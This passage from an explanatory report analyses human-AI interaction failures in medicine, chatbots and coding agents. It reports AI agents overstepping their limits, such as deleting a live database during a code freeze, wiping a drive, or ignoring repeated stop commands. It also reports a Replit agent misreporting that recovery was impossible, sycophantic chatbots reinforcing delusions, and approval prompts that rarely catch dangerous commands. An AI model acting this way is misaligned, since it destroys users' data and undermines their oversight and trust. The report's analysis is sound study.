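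Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been an effect that disappears once the software is gone. That would reconcile their results with Poland's, but not with Japan's, where doctors were still using the software in other rooms. However, three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss. The less experienced Norwegian doctors could also have improved, since their last phase came about 17 months after their first.

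The Norwegian result is also consistent with a real decline. For experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval overlaps with that of the Polish estimate, which was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian trial excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so any decline may mostly affect the detection of small growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare to confirm this.

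The Polish study is therefore a reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of such a decline among clinicians.

### Measuring skill loss properly

The software was off during every examination that Budzyń and colleagues compared, so it could not have missed a growth or marked the wrong spot. If AI did cause the decline, it did so through the way doctors had adapted to it, which makes this an interaction error. A more accurate model could still make the problem worse, because a detector that rarely misses anything gives doctors little reason to keep searching.

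Researchers need to measure the change among doctors who get the software minus the change over the same months among doctors who don't. If detection at similar centres without the software had fallen by 4 points that winter, only 2 of the 6 points would be attributable to introducing it. Randomly assigning centres to start now or a year later would provide this comparison without permanently denying anyone the software.

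With rates like Poland's, such a study would need about 1,700 unassisted examinations in each of four groups (early and late starters, before and after) to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point effect. Differences between doctors would raise that number. Researchers could also show every doctor the same recorded examinations at intervals, which is cheaper and removes differences between patients, though doctors may be more watchful during a test.

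The researchers could then withdraw the software for a month and test the doctors in the first days and again at the end. A quick recovery would suggest a habit of lower vigilance rather than a loss of skill. They could also give some centres a less sensitive detector and compare how much unassisted performance falls, to measure the model's indirect contribution.

### How agreement can strengthen a false belief

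With a chatbot, repeated use can change what people believe. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with more confidence and gets more support. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of this loop. Its user is perfectly rational and starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. Each round has four steps:

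1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure of a claim, she states it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports accurately. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief by the rules of probability, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

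Each report multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. If the user happens to voice the false claim first and the chatbot supports it, her belief in it rises from 50% to 60%. She is now more likely to voice it again and receive more support. Her belief reaches 88% when reports for the false claim outnumber those against it by five. It passes 99%, Chandra and colleagues' threshold for a "catastrophic" spiral, when the margin is 12.

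To separate the loop from plain misinformation, they added a chatbot that invents evidence at random, whatever the user believes. The extreme cases show the difference most clearly:

| Chatbot | Users who become 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Always impartial | Under 1% |
| Always invents evidence at random | About 23% |
| Always invents evidence that supports the user | About 50% |

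The last figure came from the simulations, and the other two were calculated from the model's settings. False information alone therefore accounts for about 23 points, and matching it to the user's opinion adds about 27.

Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced the spirals but did not eliminate them, because it could still select which true evidence to mention. Checking each reply for accuracy would not reveal this problem. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but a warned user was still more likely to spiral with a moderately sycophantic chatbot than with an impartial one. If the chatbot agreed almost every time, the warned user was less likely to spiral than with a moderately sycophantic one, because the pattern was easy to notice.

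The simulation shows that a loop can form without any careless reasoning, but not how often it forms in real life. The simulated user learns about the claim only from the chatbot, whereas most people also have friends, news and their own experience. Losing these other sources may be why isolation is dangerous, although the simulation does not test this.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which the chatbot generates examples by assuming that the user's hypothesis is true. Suppose someone must find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 and guesses "even numbers that go up by two". A chatbot that offers 8, 10, 12 seems to confirm the guess, but those numbers also fit the rule "any increasing numbers", so the user gains confidence without learning which rule is correct. The paper uses a version of this puzzle to compare chatbots that confirm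 people's guesses with chatbots that challenge them, which is a harmless way to study the loop in real people.

### Evidence from chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Many of these people came through a support group. A language model labelled each message using 28 codes, such as whether the user expressed a delusion. It marked 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. Among the chatbots' messages, it marked more than 70% as sycophantic and 21.2% as claiming or hinting that the chatbot was sentient.

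These rates describe people who had already come to harm, and the team left out logs with no sign of delusion, so the rates don't measure how common such conversations are or whether the chatbots agreed more with these users than with others. The labels were also imperfect, matching the researchers' majority judgement 77.9% of the time in a test sample. When two researchers checked all 133 messages labelled as violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. GPT-5 was also sycophantic in these logs, but there was too little data to compare the two.

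*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed conversations from the same project to find out how the user and the chatbot influence each other. It compared a statistical model in which influence runs both ways with one without the chatbot's influence on the user. The two-way model fitted much better (p < 0.001), so the chatbot's earlier messages helped to predict whether the user would later endorse a delusion.

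A loop would produce that pattern, but prediction does not prove causation. A change of topic could make both sides sound more delusional. The labelling may also create part of the link, because Moore and colleagues' labelling model was given the three preceding messages with each message it judged. A delusional reply from the chatbot could therefore lead the model to label the user's next message delusional too. With nearly 400,000 messages, even a weak influence can be statistically significant.

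*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on rates among ordinary users. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. It also checked conversations where that potential was at least moderate for signs that the distortion had happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

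| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

The study found no signs of distorted moral judgements, but people may not notice or mention them. Sharma and colleagues consider their rates of actual distortion a probable lower bound, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But the rates could also be too high. If the larger model wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 4,000, those errors would account for about half of the 0.048%. In validation, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is not precise enough to rule out that error rate.

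In most conversations that distorted users' beliefs, the distortion grew as users sought confirmation, received it and built on it. In most conversations where users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions, they did so to about the same degree throughout. This loss of autonomy therefore looks more like a steady habit than an escalating one, at least within one conversation. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not follow a person from one conversation to the next, so a belief that grew over several weeks would appear as a series of unrelated chats.

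### Separating the model from the loop

The tendency to agree is a property of the model, and Chandra and colleagues attribute it to training on human feedback, because people often rate agreeable answers highly. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion. If developers train on such ratings, users' approval strengthens the tendency in later models. When a developer has promised that its chatbot will not simply agree with users, simply agreeing is a component failure, even if every statement is true.

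The growth of a false belief from one exchange to the next is an effect of the interaction. An investigator can study the chatbot's part in it by finding the message where the chatbot first endorsed the belief and sending the same claim several times in a new conversation. If the model endorses the claim there too, the earlier conversation was not needed, but if it does so only with the full history, the accumulated conversation made the difference. Endorsing a false claim after a long conversation may still be a weakness in the model, but tests with single messages would miss it.

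Tracking changes in users requires an experiment with people, using the same three kinds of chatbot as in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. One group would use a chatbot that tends to agree with the user. Another would use one that makes just as many unsupported claims but chooses them without regard to the user's opinion, and a third would use an impartial one. The researchers would record people's beliefs before the first chat, every week during use, and again some weeks after use ended.

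The difference between the impartial group and the group given unrelated claims would measure the effect of bad information. The difference between the group given unrelated claims and the group whose chatbot agreed would measure the effect of the loop. For safety, the study should use topics where a false belief does no harm, such as number puzzles or invented products, but the results might then understate the effects on beliefs that matter deeply to people.

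## Examining failures of agents that act for users

A chatbot's false claim usually does no harm until somebody acts on it. An AI agent edits files, runs commands or spends money itself, often many times between messages from its user. If Lena had given an agent access to her orders folder instead of asking for a script, the first sign of a mistake might have been the missing invoices.

An investigator still has to judge whether the agent's actions were right for the input it received. But it is only fair to expect users to catch mistakes that they had a chance to catch, so the investigator also needs to find out:

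- what the user could know beforehand about what the agent was able and allowed to do;
- what they could see while it worked;
- whether they could stop it before the harmful action took effect;
- whether they could undo the action afterwards.

### The 695 incidents

These questions come from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, in which four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University analysed publicly reported failures. They started with 3,754 records from two collections, the AIAAIC repository (2,249) and the AI Incident Database (1,505), as they stood on June 17, 2026. To find the records about agents, they searched for 98 named products, the tag "agentic", and "agent" or "bot" in the titles. This gave them 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.

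They then read the source reports and excluded 255 records. Of these, 135 involved no real agent, 52 involved an agent that had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved problems that did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695 incidents.

Two of the researchers independently screened 50 candidates and later coded 139 of the incidents. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.85 for screening, 0.95 for the level of autonomy, and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the kinds of failure. That is good agreement, though both researchers had helped write the definitions.

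The search missed an estimated 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total. The researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the missed incidents probably affect the counts more than the categories.

The researchers coded autonomy as low when the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, as in an ordinary chat, and as high when the agent led the work and the user only delegated, approved or observed. There were 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones. The 12 kinds of failure fall into three stages, and one incident could involve several kinds:

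| Stage | Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear role: people do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| | Unclear provenance: they cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| | Limited visibility: they cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
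| | Insufficient control: they cannot easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| | Boundary violation: it does more than the user thought they had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| When wrong | Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| | No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to prevent its effect | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
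| | Failed intervention or handoff: an attempt to stop the agent or pass control to a person does not work | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| | No effective repair: people cannot undo or correct the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Over time | Behavioural drift: the agent gradually departs from its role or from what the user wants | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| | Overextended authority: permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
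| | Unhealthy dependency: people come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

Every kind of failure occurred at both levels, and boundary violations were equally common in each. The largest relative difference is in timely intervention. A chat user usually has time to reject a wrong answer, but an agent may finish a harmful action before anyone sees it. The researchers draw no conclusions from the sizes of these differences because the counts depend on which failures became public.

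### What users could know, see, stop and undo

A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs near his home, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card, which was a boundary violation. He apparently didn't know that a request for information could end in a purchase. An agent that could only report back would have given him a list.

An agent can also gain a user's authority without the user noticing. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The affected customers had never dealt with the agent, so they could not see or stop what it was doing.

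A user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. The problem was that the user couldn't see which files it was removing until the folder was gone.

Even a user who sees the problem may be unable to stop it in time. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw start deleting her emails in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

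Whether an action can be undone often depends on a technical detail the user never chose. Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's cache, but it ran a command that deleted a whole drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

The best-known case of an agent acting too fast for anyone to intervene is from April 2026, when a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleted the database and its backups and led to a 30-hour outage.

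A post on Bubbles describes how this happened. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a set of credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and searched for an access token that would let it. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave full authority to delete live data. Railway's system did not require confirmation for the deletion, and it stored the backups in the same volume.

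The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* cautions that some of these details come from the chatbot's own account and that the data eventually proved recoverable. If that account is right, the agent made the first error, because its task did not include deleting a volume. But closer supervision during those nine seconds would hardly have helped. It is more useful to ask what PocketOS could have known earlier. According to The Verge, the company had not realised what the token allowed.

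### Attributing the Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems.

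According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Lemkin had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. He said it fabricated reports and user data, and claimed that recovery was impossible. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. The software blogger Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin eventually tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

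Any reasonable specification for a coding agent requires it to obey an explicit instruction to change nothing. If the model received the freeze instruction, deleting the database was a component failure by the model. If the surrounding software dropped the instruction before it reached the model, the software was at fault, which is still a component failure. Confirming which happened would require the full logs. The agent's later statement that it had "panicked" does not settle the matter, because a model can write a plausible explanation of an event without any record of what caused it.

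The substitution tests can be applied here as thought experiments. A model that obeyed the freeze would not have deleted anything. Another ordinary user in Lemkin's place would probably have made little difference, since the instruction was already clear, but a more cautious user might have kept the agent away from live data. In a post quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin complained that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". He therefore had some warning that the freeze was unreliable, as did anyone at Replit who was monitoring how well its agent followed instructions.

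Changing the permissions would have worked even if the model still did not follow the freeze. If the freeze had removed the agent's write access to the live database, the agent's command would have failed. But the freeze seems to have been only an instruction, which the model could fail to follow.

The model therefore started the failure by disobeying instructions, while its permissions and the missing safeguards determined the extent of the damage. Both problems need fixing, since retraining might make disobedience rarer, but a single lapse could still destroy a database that the agent is allowed to delete. According to Geeks Around Globe, Replit's fixes included separating databases and making rollback safer, which would limit the damage from any model.

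The false claim about recovery should be a separate finding. It was another component failure, and it nearly made a temporary loss permanent because Lemkin seems to have believed it at first. A visible "restore" button would have let him check the claim without searching the documentation.

### Why "interaction failure" is a wider category

The Carnegie Mellon researchers define a human-agent interaction failure as a breakdown in the interaction between a person and an agent that has negative consequences for the people who use or encounter the agent. The definition doesn't depend on whether each part met its specification, so the Replit case qualifies even though the agent disobeyed its user.

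Another of their incidents is even further from an interaction error. Lovable's website-building agent wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted everyone else. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw. The researchers accurately classify this as an undetected failure, and somebody should have caught it, but the original error was in the code the agent wrote.

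The 695 incidents therefore include some in which a component failed, so the number is not evidence that models are seldom at fault. Like "e-iatrogenesis", the category also requires harm, so it leaves out near misses.

A single incident can contain both kinds of error. PocketOS had created its token for an ordinary purpose without realising what else it allowed, and the token worked as Railway had designed it. PocketOS's misunderstanding fits the definition of an interaction error, but the agent's decision to use the token was a fault in the model.

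The wider category is useful for finding controls that would have limited the harm, whoever was at fault. The study also concludes that the form of a failure depended less often on the model's competence than on its configuration, such as how much it did before involving the user again. The Replit and PocketOS cases make this plausible. But the study compared reports about different systems doing different tasks, and did not run one model under two configurations, so it cannot measure how much competence and configuration each contributed.

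### What public incidents leave out

Like medical device reports, public incident reports do not show how often failures happen. They probably overrepresent severe harm, consumer products and English-language stories. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so some of the differences between the two groups may come from newer products or changes in what journalists cover.

Two levels of autonomy are also too few. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The incident study classes an agent as highly autonomous whether the user approves its plan before it starts or only reads a summary afterwards, although the user could have prevented the harm only in the first case. An investigator should record the actual controls instead. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents,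 has suitable fields, including which actions need approval, whether one approval covers all later actions, whether the user can revoke it, and how the user can see what the agent does and stop it.

Failures recorded in ordinary work are mostly much milder. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 90.5% of these episodes, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

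Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. A developer who ran five sessions a day would run that many in roughly a year, so the episodes are rare but not negligible. The estimate is very rough because the AI model that rated severity matched the experts' rating only 64% of the time, and the logs came from developers who had made them public. The study also missed any problem that a developer fixed without mentioning it.

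Tang and colleagues' findings on causes are a further reason not to assume that the interaction is at fault. They attributed 36% of the episodes to the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction, which is a component failure, and only 15% to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction. They could not determine the cause of 27%.

### How closely people supervise agents

Users mostly correct agents after the fact. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, and Tang and colleagues used an earlier part of the same dataset. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in about 46%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. The median turn lasted around 20 seconds, which leaves little time to read what the agent is doing or interrupt it.

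Users seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, a share that grew with experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, adds that interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Experienced users may be watching for trouble instead of approving each step. A user who is watching can stop an agent that spends ten minutes on a bad approach, but not one that deletes a database in nine seconds.

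Users can also observe only part of what an agent does. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants understood agents mainly through visible results such as file changes and logs, and were less sure how the agents made decisions or used data.

Approval prompts are meant to let users stop an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they examine a plan more closely than a single command.

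Anthropic tested this more directly in a coding study for which it hired 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, much as researchers plant errors in medical advice. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The share who refused was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

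The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user would. The decline may also partly reflect differences between people, because those who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product. Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced approval of each action as the default on several of its plans, and in the same test that check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Even with these reservations, a catch rate of 13.6% is probably too low for the prompt to be a dependable safeguard.

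Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files. 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

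Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action without close review. Perhaps careful people inspect code and actions alike, or perhaps a concrete change is easier to judge than a command.

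An approval in the log shows that the user was formally able to stop the action, but not that they had a realistic chance to do so. The investigator should check what the prompt displayed and how many harmless prompts came before it. If about 19 in 20 professional testers approve a dangerous command after 50 prompts, it is hard to call a user unreasonable for doing the same.

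## Changing the design and measuring again

When a permission prompt stops so few dangerous commands, the next step is to change the prompt and count again how many it stops. Comparing the two counts shows whether the change works. It is also a substitution test, because if harm falls when only the interface or workflow has changed, the old design contributed to it. The users and cases must be similar in both counts, and ideally people are assigned at random to the old or the new design.

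A successful redesign does not clear the model. Suppose a hospital tries two models with two versions of a screen and counts harmful errors per 1,000 cases:

| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 15 |
| New model | 12 | 8 |

Changing only the screen prevents 25 errors and changing only the model prevents 28, so both the old screen and the old model contributed. A team that tested only the screen would miss the model, a cause at least as large. With the new model, the new screen prevents only four errors, so the hospital should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

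A redesign that makes no difference is weaker evidence, since the designers may have altered the wrong feature or altered it too little.

### Who gives an opinion first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested two diagnostic workflows with 70 US clinicians. Clinicians pasted a written case into GPT-4, which had a long set of standing instructions but no extra training. In one workflow, they saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. In the other, they answered first, pasted in their answers with the case, and could then revise them. The system also compared the two opinions and commented on each diagnosis.

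| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% | Not reported |
| AI's opinion second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI's opinion first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | Not reported |

Both workflows beat conventional resources. However, the 75% comes from the first answers of the clinicians who saw the AI second, so a second look could explain part of their improvement.

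The order made little difference to the overall score. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval (−1.7 to 7.6) includes zero, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. For the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). That is a reason to test the order again, but this was one of several comparisons, and its interval only just excluded zero.

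The AI-second workflow records what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's answer, an advantage that the scores don't reflect. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of its 146 cases and fell in 12. Clinicians in the AI-first workflow may also have abandoned good answers because of the AI, but those cases can't be counted because that workflow didn't record their initial answers.

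Having the clinician answer first had a less obvious drawback, because the clinician's answers influenced the AI. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases and 3% of AI-first cases. The AI had been instructed to disregard the clinician's answers, so using them was a component failure, but the workflow had exposed it to them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested ways to counter this influence in newer models, such as telling the model that the clinician is inexperienced. A simpler remedy would be to send the AI only the case and hide its opinion until the clinician has answered.

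Everett and colleagues also compare their results with the first trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring. That trial gave physicians ordinary GPT-4 and found no significant benefit. The AI's median score when working alone was similar in both trials (92% in the first and 89.5% in the second). Physicians without AI also scored similarly in both. Everett and colleagues therefore credit the improvement to the customised system rather than to a better model.

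That is plausible, but the participants also differed. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one. The new workflow also had clinicians paste in the whole case, so they couldn't leave out a symptom. This alone might explain much of the gain. A trial could separate the effect of pasting in the case from that of the rest of the workflow by having everyone paste in the whole case and giving half of them ordinary GPT-4.

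### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also try to stop people from accepting advice too quickly by adding cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick decision and make the person think it through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these with 199 people online in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

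In the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or had no AI. These are the shares who identified the right ingredient:

| | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

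Wrong advice had lowered accuracy by 41 points, and forcing people to think recovered 19 of them. It did not significantly improve the overall result, probably because people also benefited less from good advice. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% with the forcing designs. That 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance.

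Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to choose a remedy. On the whole task, including the replacement, the improvement when the advice was wrong was significant only among people who enjoy mental effort.

Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load. Asking what would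 happen if a step changed was less effective, although users considered it more helpful. Using both prompts brought no further benefit.

How much work it takes to check an answer may matter more than being told to check it. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

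Designers can use this by making errors easy to see. In the myasthenia gravis case from Qazi's trial, software that required each cited test to link to its result would have exposed the invented muscle test without a lengthy search.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and sources

A warning is cheaper than a forcing design because people can read it and carry on. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes to advice from GPT-4o in an experiment with 400 people. One added a sentence reminding users to verify the information. Another highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability, and the third gave the reasoning but left out the final answer. Participants answered law school admission questions alone, saw advice that was right half the time, and answered again. When the advice differed from their first answer, they responded as follows:

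| Design | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer made people reject more bad advice. People also seemed to reject more good advice, though that effect was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice, and it did not do so in a second task, in which people estimated the number of beans in a jar.

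None of the designs significantly improved the accuracy of the final answers. Reducing overreliance can only help if users have something better to rely on, and on the law school questions, people's own first answers were right only 36% of the time. Someone who rejected bad advice therefore often kept a different wrong answer.

Highlighting based on word probability can also flag correct claims and miss false ones. A model may assign a low probability to a word only because it could have stated the same fact with a synonym, and it may assign high probabilities to the words of a false claim. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate, which suggests that the highlighting lowered their trust in general.

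The disclaimer added little reading time, but Bo and colleagues doubt that its effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that never changes. Their participants saw it only four times. They also answered every question alone first, which is itself a forcing design, so a disclaimer might work less well for someone who goes straight to the chatbot.

Displaying sources may have the opposite effect to a warning, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted wrong advice less often when a source seemed to support it. But their judgements of the sources helped predict whether the AI was right. On the questions that three physicians rated, it was right 93% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting source, and 66% of the time otherwise.

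Removing the sources might therefore do more harm than good. If physicians had treated every answer as they treated those without a supporting source, they would have adopted about 52 fewer correct answers and kept about 13 more of their own correct ones. This calculation assumes that the apparent support caused them to change their minds, which the study did not establish. A safer change would be to keep the sources and show the exact passage that is supposed to support each claim.

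### Too many correct alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with warnings that people see every day. Prictor's figure of 49% to 96% for ignored or disabled drug alerts comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, in which van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers. They counted overrides, where a clinician went ahead with an order despite the alert, possibly after careful thought.

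As with approval prompts, a high override rate does not prove carelessness. If only five of 100 alerts call for a change, a perfect doctor will override the other 95. An investigator needs to know how many of the five the doctor acted on, so someone has to review the patients' records.

Alerts can take up so much time and attention that clinicians start to override important ones along with the rest, a problem known as alert fatigue. The number of alerts and the way they interrupt work can then cause an error, even if every alert correctly warns of a real drug interaction. Van der Sijs and colleagues list other contributing conditions, such as unclear information and alerts that are awkward to handle.

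More recent figures are similar. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that one hospital's software issued 7,098 interaction alerts for 92,272 orders, or about one for every 13, and that doctors overrode 92% of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a survey of British nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. Busier wards might produce both more alerts and less vigilance, so the survey does not establish that the alerts caused the difference.

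Showing fewer unimportant alerts should make the rest more credible. If a hospital removed 80 harmless alerts from the 100 in the example, one in four of those left would matter, instead of one in 20. The same review lists ways to do this or to make clinicians consider serious alerts more carefully, including ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding the most serious ones, and filtering alerts with machine learning. The evidence so far comes from studies at single sites.

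A well-chosen alert can still change what doctors do. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes a before-and-after test for patients with bacterial sinus infections. At first the software only logged when an alert would have appeared, and later it interrupted the prescriber with the alert. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and the median time to acknowledge the alert was seven seconds. Other changes over time could have contributed, but supportive care, which the researchers used as a comparison, did not change significantly.

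Stronger interruptions can block good decisions as well as bad ones. Two hospitals in Philadelphia ran a randomised trial of an alert that made it very hard to order the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately, and the trial ended early. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm, and the hospitals replaced the alert with a call from a pharmacist, who can discuss whether the patient is an exception.

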